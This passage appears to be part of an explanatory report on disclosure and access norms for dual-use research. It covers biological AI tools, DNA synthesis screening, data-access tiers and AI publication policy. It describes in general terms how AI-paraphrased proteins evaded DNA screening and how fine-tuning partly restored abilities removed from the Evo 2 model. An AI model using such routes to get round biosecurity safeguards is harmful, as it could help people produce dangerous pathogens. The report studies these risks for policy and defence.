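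The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, was not convinced that they had shown one, because past weapons programmes had often found that what seemed possible in theory did not work in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software. Only further experiments could have settled her doubts, and the researchers were right to refuse to do them.

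### The protein designers' pledge

Protein designers use AI to invent proteins that do not exist in nature, for uses such as medicines. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on the safety of this work. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports that in the statement that followed in 2024, more than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm". The number of signatories later passed 170.

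Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, report that the signatories also agreed to develop tests for dangerous abilities, to run them before releasing a model, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* also commits them to reporting research practices that raise concern. Like most biologists and AI researchers, the signatories generally favoured open access, but they accepted that some systems might need restrictions while their risks were unresolved.

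The promise about DNA reflects a practical point in the statement, quoted by The Decoder, that a protein designed on a computer can do no harm "unless it is physically produced". The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further and proposed, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, regulating the machines that make proteins and leaving AI research alone.

The pledge is voluntary and relies on signatories to keep their word and on colleagues to report those who do not. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research* criticises it as "relatively short on concrete actions". GeekWire noted that the early signatories did not include researchers at Google DeepMind, which had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The company said it followed Google's own principles.

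Epoch AI's survey suggests that testing before release has not become a norm in the field. Of the models surveyed, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment and 2.3% had a documented test for dangerous abilities. Most of these were general language models from large companies. About 17 of the other models (1.4%) had any documented safeguard. These figures do not show whether the signatories broke their promises, because Epoch AI did not count their models separately and many of the models may have needed no safeguard. Epoch AI practises managed access itself, as it published the database without the details of safeguards, which researchers with a legitimate interest can request.

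Some life scientists and AI developers now want the law to enforce part of what the protein designers promised. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, they ask legislators to require the screening of DNA orders.

### The flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones. More than 40 of them belong to a consortium that sets common standards. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a workshop, Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience tested whether this screening still worked when people used AI to redesign proteins, and found that it often did not. Microsoft's *What does it mean to paraphrase a protein?* reports that thousands of altered versions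 of dangerous proteins got past the screening software.

The team treated this as a security flaw. They worked with others in the industry to develop and install better screening software, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025. This process closely resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the parallel with cybersecurity "an excellent starting point". But a programmer can usually confirm a software flaw by exploiting it on a test machine. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out at the workshop that nobody could make the altered proteins to see whether they would be effective weapons. The new software catches more of the altered sequences, but nobody knows how many of those would have been dangerous.

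The team gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, because publishing the study in full would have helped people who wanted to evade screening, and publishing only a summary would have prevented other scientists from checking it. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want access must give IBBIS their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then considers the request. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.

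The US advisory board had no such system for the bird flu papers in 2011. This time the authors set one up while preparing their manuscript, and they chose a non-profit to run it, which kept them outside American freedom of information law.

The committee can turn away people who have no good reason to see the material, but it has little control over what approved researchers do with the files. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised this objection to all such schemes at the workshop: "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." It would be safer to have researchers work with the material on a computer that IBBIS controlled, without ever receiving a copy.

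Diggans was also dissatisfied with how the team had decided what to withhold. The reviewers disagreed widely, and the team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers had the most influence. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any one reviewer could have a harmless passage removed, and a vote would reduce the problem here too. Diggans wanted the field to agree on what counts as a significant information hazard. Nick Sofroniew, whose company EvolutionaryScale builds protein models, said its outside experts had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks.

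### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. Researchers at the Arc Institute in California, the chip company Nvidia and several universities trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code from all branches of life, so that it could predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. In February 2025 they publicly released the model, its code and its training data. They had first removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They connect their precautions with the protein designers' pledge.

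Three tests suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the next letter in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses were unrelated to the mutations' measured effects. When testers tried to get it to produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The developers ran these tests themselves, although they had consulted biosecurity experts who had written about the risks of an earlier version.

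Despite the exclusion, the Arc Institute has used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect only bacteria, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that the institute tested 285 designs and 16 worked. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, describes the hope that AI-designed viruses will become medical tools and the fear that a later model could design deadly ones.

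Excluding viral data from training mainly harms virologists' work. EvolutionaryScale also removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its model ESM3, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model worse at some tasks and less useful to vaccine developers.

The main weakness of excluding data is that someone else can put it back. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might defeat the safeguard. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team including two Evo 2 coauthors then tried this with viruses of the excluded kind, and the model became better at predicting others it had not seen. Better prediction is a long way from designing a virus that works, but the experiment shows that the exclusion makes misuse harder without ruling it out. The Arc Institute cannot withdraw the model,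 since people have downloaded it more than 100,000 times.

Restoring the data still takes computing power and some expertise, so the exclusion is probably better at stopping casual misuse than misuse by a skilled team. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers have removed, which would weaken any safeguard that relies mainly on restricting a single dataset or tool.

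### Grading data by risk

If anyone can undo an exclusion by adding data, it matters who can get the data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to treat certain biological data much like sensitive health records. In the version by Bloomfield and colleagues, all data about pathogens would fall into one of five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much they might add to the dangerous abilities of an AI model:

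| Level | Kind of data, in general terms | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes human viruses dangerous | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
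| 4 | Data on changes that could make a pandemic virus worse | Users who have passed screening in advance |

For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work inside a "trusted research environment", where they send their program to a secure computer that holds the data and may take away only results that someone has checked. English health researchers already analyse patients' records this way. Unlike the arrangement for the screening study, this approach would not require anyone to hand over the files. It is unproven for training large AI models, which need far more computing power than most medical statistics.

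Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board of experts to write rules clear enough that researchers need little judgement to apply them. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would bind companies as well as researchers with public grants. American policies on dangerous pathogens have largely failed to bind companies.

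The best evidence for the plan is that Evo 2 and ESM3 performed worse on viruses when trained without viral data, though this is weaker evidence for the exact levels. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that data from experiments measuring what a virus does is more dangerous to train on than its genetic sequence alone, but they acknowledge that some models predict a good deal from sequences. If larger models don't need the experimental data, Bloomfield and colleagues would have to redraw the levels.

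The plan also covers only new data. Copies of existing viral genomes are held all over the world, so the plan could not have prevented the experiment that partly undid Evo 2's safeguard. The reply is that the most worrying data are expensive to produce and much of them do not exist yet. This has some support from Epoch AI's analysis, which found that a shortage of good data seems to hold back biological AI more than a shortage of computing power.

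A harder objection is that the controls could delay research in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia who otherwise admires the plan, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research might have fallen into the plan's upper levels. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious this one was. An exception triggered automatically when a new disease appeared in people would avoid the delay, but it would release the data when they might be most dangerous.

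*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes controlling the models instead, with stricter conditions of access for tools that carry more risk. Managed access would also give developers some idea of how people use their tools. It works only for models that are not already free to download, so the two plans cover different cases.

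### Small laboratories and harmless research

Most computational biology is harmless. Participants in the National Academies workshop generally placed it at the low end of a scale of concern and saw a clear danger in only a small part of it. The US policy of July 2026 exempts most in silico research. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed the model capabilities that would worry them most and judged that developers had fully achieved and validated only one. EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium, warns in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) that heavy restrictions could hold back vaccines, medicine and agriculture.

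Supporters of controls agree with nearly all of this. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax" and to begin with model abilities that could lead to a pandemic. They take their categories from decades of argument over experiments on pathogens but advise against relying on lists of named organisms, because a model may help with an unlisted one. So the disagreement is mostly about whether officials would keep the restricted class small. The 2025 suspension of American grants for tuberculosis research gives scientists some reason to doubt that they would.

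Controls would also be hardest on scientists with the least money. Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested at the workshop that these scientists should help design the rules. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative said that academic researchers and small start-ups could not afford to run managed access themselves, and that governments would have to pay. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure platform for small laboratories, with fees to help cover its running costs. This would help laboratories in poorer countries less, since they might have to pay an American platform for data they could once have downloaded.

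Access controls can impose delays as well as costs. The committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Deadlines and appeals would help if the board had enough staff to handle them. Managed access may also benefit researchers. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data are scattered among systems that do not work together, and proposes managed access partly to make the data more useful. Small laboratories could benefit more than large ones, which can afford to assemble their own collections.

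The workshop's participants disagreed most about who should do the checking. The virologist Michael Imperiale thought "the publication stage is way too late". The American Society for Microbiology's committee for risky papers has never rejected one on security grounds. Journals have even less influence over AI models. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that many developers do not care about publishing papers and post their models online instead.

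Several participants wanted researchers and their funders to consider the risks before a project starts. Imperiale warned that researchers know their work best but are optimistic about it and often unaware of the dangers, which is consistent with surveys of life scientists. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, said funders know less about the risks than the people building the models, and that his organisation had struggled to find guidance.

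Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, which stores research data from many fields, thought that tiers of access would be fairly easy to build but that scientists should not have to run them. Dryad's staff already check every submitted dataset. If they decide not to publish one, they direct its authors to a repository with tighter access controls.

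## Whether biology's disclosure norms suit AI research

AI researchers who want rules for risky work can borrow them from biology or computer security, where people have argued about disclosure for decades. Either set of rules may fail in a field where knowledge spreads differently. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed comparing fields by whether publishing a result helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people who want to stop them.

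### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication does little harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from one another. Researchers often also argue that a rival team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ignore this second argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is good advice for a professional society writing a rule for its members, but less convincing for a single laboratory with no such rule, which might withhold a useful warning without keeping anything secret.

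Attackers must also find the research, understand it, and have the money, equipment or skill to apply it. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. In an AI release, a new idea helps expert teams that had not thought of it, code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who cannot afford to train one.

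Defenders gain little from a warning about an obvious danger, and more from one about a hidden weakness. To act on the warning, they need a remedy that works, enough people to develop it, and a way to get it to everyone at risk. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Software fixes can often reach everyone over the internet, but nobody can update locks that way.

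Publishing some kinds of knowledge hardly helps people protect themselves against its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research on enriching uranium, which would have helped a country in the 1960s build a bomb but not a better bunker. Publishing research on how to make a virus has the same drawback if nobody can develop a vaccine against that virus.

### Why software is a poor guide

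In the dispute over GPT-2, both sides used arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Grover's developers, who had built their model to write fake news, argued that attackers could easily make their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate GPT-2, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, while people who find software flaws often wait about one month.

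Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software. Attackers have a good chance of finding a software flaw on their own, and the maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Misuse of AI more often exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and a software patch can't change that. A system to detect fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

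Detectors may also help attackers. When Grover's developers filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect than before, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They did not estimate the fraction. They left out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so research that would increase misuse may still be worth publishing.

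Computer security itself has since moved away from their description, because Claude Mythos found flaws much faster than maintainers had time to patch them.

### A worked illustration

The simple model here is not from Shevlane and Dafoe, who give no formula. Its numbers are invented to show how the factors work together.

Let *p* be the chance that attackers get the knowledge without publication, and *f* the share of harm that defences prevent after publication. Assume that attackers have the knowledge once researchers publish it, and that defences come only with publication. If attackers who have the knowledge and face no defences would do 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is *p* when researchers stay silent and 1 − *f* when they publish. Publishing therefore lowers expected harm if 1 − *f* is less than *p*.

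| Result | *p* | *f* | Harm if silent: *p* | Harm if published: 1 − *f* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Publish |
| Pathogen result | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Stay silent |
| AI method | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Stay silent |

The answer for the AI method is the easiest to reverse. Publishing becomes the better choice if *p* rises above 0.7, perhaps because attackers are close to finding the method themselves, or if *f* rises above 0.5. A defence could be that effective if a few large companies could install it for everyone, as e-mail providers do with spam filters.

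The answer also changes if many attackers cannot use what they read. Suppose those who read the published method have only a 60% chance of being able to apply it, while those who discover it themselves can always use it. The expected harm from publishing then falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, less than the 0.5 expected from silence.

The model leaves out the option of telling only the defenders. If they can prepare as well in private as they could after publication, attackers still get the knowledge with probability *p* but then face the defences, so the expected harm is *p*(1 − *f*). This is 0.12 for the software flaw, 0.095 for the pathogen result and 0.35 for the AI method. Each figure is lower than the expected harm from either silence or publication, which is the basic argument for coordinated disclosure and managed access.

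Details shared with defenders may leak to attackers. With these numbers, telling defenders about the AI method is better than silence as long as the chance of a leak is below about 43%. For the pathogen result, a 0.6% chance cancels the benefit, because defenders can do so little with the details. Few systems for sharing the bird flu details with laboratories in dozens of countries could have kept the risk below that level.

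The model also leaves out timing, accidents, and the competition between developers that may lead them to neglect safety. Timing matters because a year's delay may be valuable even if attackers are certain to get the knowledge eventually. Nobody can measure *p* or *f* for a new method, so people cannot use the model to settle an argument, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about. For example, Whittlestone and Ovadya describe researchers who doubt that holding research back works, and that disagreement is largely about *p*.

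### Review before and during research

A biologist who needs a government grant must meet the government's rules before starting work. Whittlestone and Ovadya favoured considering early review for AI too, since a laboratory that drops or changes a dangerous project has less to withhold later. They also saw that it would be difficult, because much AI research aims at general abilities that people could use for almost anything, while a virologist can usually name the organism and the property under study.

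Since 2021, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence has required an ethics board's approval before it funds a project. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how biology, cybersecurity, nuclear technology and AI handle dangerous information, gives this example.

Most of the leading AI laboratories do not depend on such grants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major American universities it tracked. These companies pay for their own research, so no outside funder can require a review as a condition of funding. American rules on pathogens also don't cover most privately funded work, but in AI the privately funded groups include the developers of the most capable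 models.

Institutional review committees are easier to transfer to AI research. Universities already have boards that review research on people, but these boards mainly protect the participants, so a project could pass review and still endanger everyone else. Happe and colleagues suggest explicitly requiring some boards to assess, before developers publish a new AI model for security research, how it might spread dangerous abilities.

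Wasil and colleagues proposed that companies set up "catastrophic risk review boards" with at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would consult the board early, and it would advise leaders before they published a paper or shared a model. The board might recommend leaving out details of how developers trained the model. Wasil and colleagues expected the work to be manageable because, at the rate companies were then publishing, only three to ten major decisions would need a full review. DeepMind already had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects and papers.

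Members of such a board would be judging their own employer. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a release that company leaders wanted. Biologists on a university committee may also feel pressure from colleagues, but under the 2026 American policy an outside agency decides whether to fund the riskiest work. A company board would be more credible if some members came from outside and could publish their objections.

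Wasil and colleagues also wanted researchers to complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before major releases. They took the idea partly from surgery, where checklists have reduced fatal complications. A surgical team can check whether it has the right patient and instruments, but researchers have no such clear way to tell how a paper might affect competition between AI companies. Wasil and colleagues warn that a questionnaire could create a false sense of safety if researchers treat it as a formality.

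### Screening papers and leaving out details

Journals rarely stop dangerous papers in biology, and they have even less influence in AI, where researchers often release results without waiting for peer review, as preprints or on company websites.

Many AI companies hardly publish papers. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, reports a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 AI start-ups that had each been worth more than $1 billion. Over half had never taken a leading role in a paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The researchers did not count blog posts and technical reports, so the figures understate how much companies disclose, but they show how little of this work journals could screen.

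Conferences have more influence over university researchers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and research groups, recommended in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that reviewers judge how thoroughly authors had considered the consequences of their work. A separate panel of experts from several fields would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full. Separating these two judgments would give authors less reason to be vague about dangers.

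Getting authors to acknowledge a danger does not ensure that they act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of the papers, the authors recognised that their work could be misused, but only 15% of all the papers reported countermeasures. Some authors may have taken precautions without saying so, since 43% of the papers came without code but did not give security as the reason.

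Redaction works well when a paper's main purpose is to warn people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models could help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level. It gave combined results and left out operational details. Policymakers can act on that finding without knowing exactly what the participants did.

A new method for training AI is much harder to redact. The idea may be the most useful part, and a skilled team can write its own code from a description. Withholding the trained model stops people who lack the computing power to train their own, but only until someone else releases one, as happened with GPT-2.

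Redaction also makes results harder to check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level scale of disclosure as a partial solution. At one level, authors share models, prompts or test records with approved researchers who will try to reproduce the result. At another, they publicly register what they are withholding and why, and release it once the risk has fallen. A public record would make it harder for a laboratory to let a temporary restriction become permanent without anyone noticing.

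Wasil and colleagues wanted to protect credit as well. They modeled their plan on Robert Hooke, a seventeenth-century scientist who published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could keep it secret and still prove he had found it first. Researchers would time-stamp a sensitive paper, store it encrypted, and publish it when another team announced a similar result. They could also publish it after a fixed period. American physicists preserved the dates of withheld papers in 1940 for the same reason, and Anthropic does something similar with codes computed from unpublished software flaws. But someone would have to decide what counted as a similar result, and the first team would probably still lose some citations to the second.

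### Managed access

The case of Claude Mythos showed that managed access works better for a model on a company's own servers than for a scientific paper. In September 2026, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes similar controls for AI systems that do sensitive research. Trusted institutions would verify their identity and then use the systems through a monitored online service, and the operator would keep detailed records.

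Such controls let the company choose who gets access. Wasil and colleagues draw a lesson from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. AI companies could similarly keep their trained models secret but let safety researchers test and adapt them. The nuclear bargain depended on distinguishing peaceful technology from weapons technology, which is difficult with a model that can help with almost any subject.

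### What commercial secrecy changes

Biologists designed their restraints on disclosure for a field in which scientists normally publish, but secrecy is increasingly normal in the leading AI companies. Big technology companies once attracted academics partly by promising that they could publish their discoveries. After ChatGPT's release, the top AI companies began asking employees to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

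Google DeepMind researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI and often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), relaying the Financial Times, quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors.

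Drug companies can be more open partly because patents let them publish a discovery and still stop rivals from selling it. In the article by 许, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed says that AI companies often gain little from disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody paid Google for them, according to Mohamed Abdalla, who studies AI ethics.

Commercial secrecy can reduce misuse by accident, since a method that competitors cannot read is also harder for attackers to obtain. But managers protecting a company's lead will not necessarily withhold the most dangerous information. They may hold back a harmless way to save computing power, or a study of their own model's faults, while selling access to a model with dangerous abilities.

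Outsiders often cannot tell whether a laboratory is withholding details for safety or for commercial advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and other details, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The Partnership on AI had warned two years earlier that it was hard to distinguish real concern about harm from a wish to protect valuable technology. Whittlestone and Ovadya hoped that established institutions could oversee such decisions and stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

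Secrecy can also suppress warnings. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (cited in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The following month, The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* described a similar conflict over non-disclosure agreements. Company researchers may be unable to reveal enough, whereas the bird flu dispute was about scientists who might reveal too much.

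A duty to report dangers could help without requiring companies to publish their methods. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) argues for an early warning system for AI abilities that seriously threaten security or public health. The American policy of 2026 is a precedent from biology. It requires researchers to tell their funder if a project may have become prohibited. An AI company that pays for its own research has no funder to notify, so a government would have to name someone else to receive the reports.

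### What AI researchers had adopted by 2026

The Partnership on AI made six recommendations, and the field has followed them unevenly:

| Recommendation of 2021 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authors report their contribution, its likely consequences and the computing power they used | NeurIPS asks about consequences and safeguards, but OpenAI did not disclose the computing power behind GPT-4 |
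| Researchers routinely discuss consequences | Computer scientists interviewed for a 2023 study said they rarely did |
| Research leaders review risks early | The Stanford institute does so before funding a project, and DeepMind has had an internal committee |
| Leaders commend people who identify possible harm | Google researchers still wanted the freedom to discuss risks publicly |
| Reviewers judge how well authors have considered consequences | NeurIPS has a compulsory checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason |
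| Separate experts review papers that may be dangerous | NeurIPS appointed ethics reviewers in 2021 |

NeurIPS is influential, but it is only one conference. Its rules do not apply to a company that announces a model on its own website, so the recommendations have had the most effect on researchers who were already the most open.

The Partnership on AI also suggested considering an advisory board like the American biosecurity board, preferably before a disaster made one necessary. It admitted that that board's influence was uncertain after its reversal over bird flu, and that a national board could not oversee a global field. Another suggestion was to sort AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratory work. A shared scale might have helped Anthropic and the American government in their dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

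### The case for openness

The Partnership on AI held that most research should be published as widely as possible, so that people can benefit from it and find its harms. It wanted redaction and staged release only in rare cases. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, contains principles that conflict on this point. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that one favours restricting access when misuse is likely to endanger public health or safety, while another holds that AI research should remain open and accessible to all.

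Openness lets people check what companies claim. In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to question publicly why Theranos, a blood-testing company, had so little peer-reviewed research. The company later turned out to have committed fraud. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face cares less about whether a company publishes in a journal or on a blog than about whether it releases enough code, data or trained models for others to verify its results. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable.

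Restriction can also leave a few rich laboratories to decide which risks matter and who benefits. Wasil and colleagues answer that wide sharing may give powerful methods to the least careful developers and intensify competition among developers. They concede that this argument works only if the leading laboratories are reasonably responsible, which is hard for outsiders to judge if those laboratories disclose little.

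Wasil and colleagues also point out that publication can't be undone, whereas a laboratory that stays silent can always publish later. This is a good reason to wait when the danger is serious and unclear. But time lost by waiting can't be recovered, and if attackers discover a method during the delay, defenders have lost the chance to prepare for it.

Many of the benefits of openness do not require giving everyone a dangerous model. An independent evaluator can test a company's safety claims under supervision and publish the results, provided the company does not control the report. But a small laboratory that wants to build something new may need the code and the trained model themselves, for which managed access is a poor substitute.
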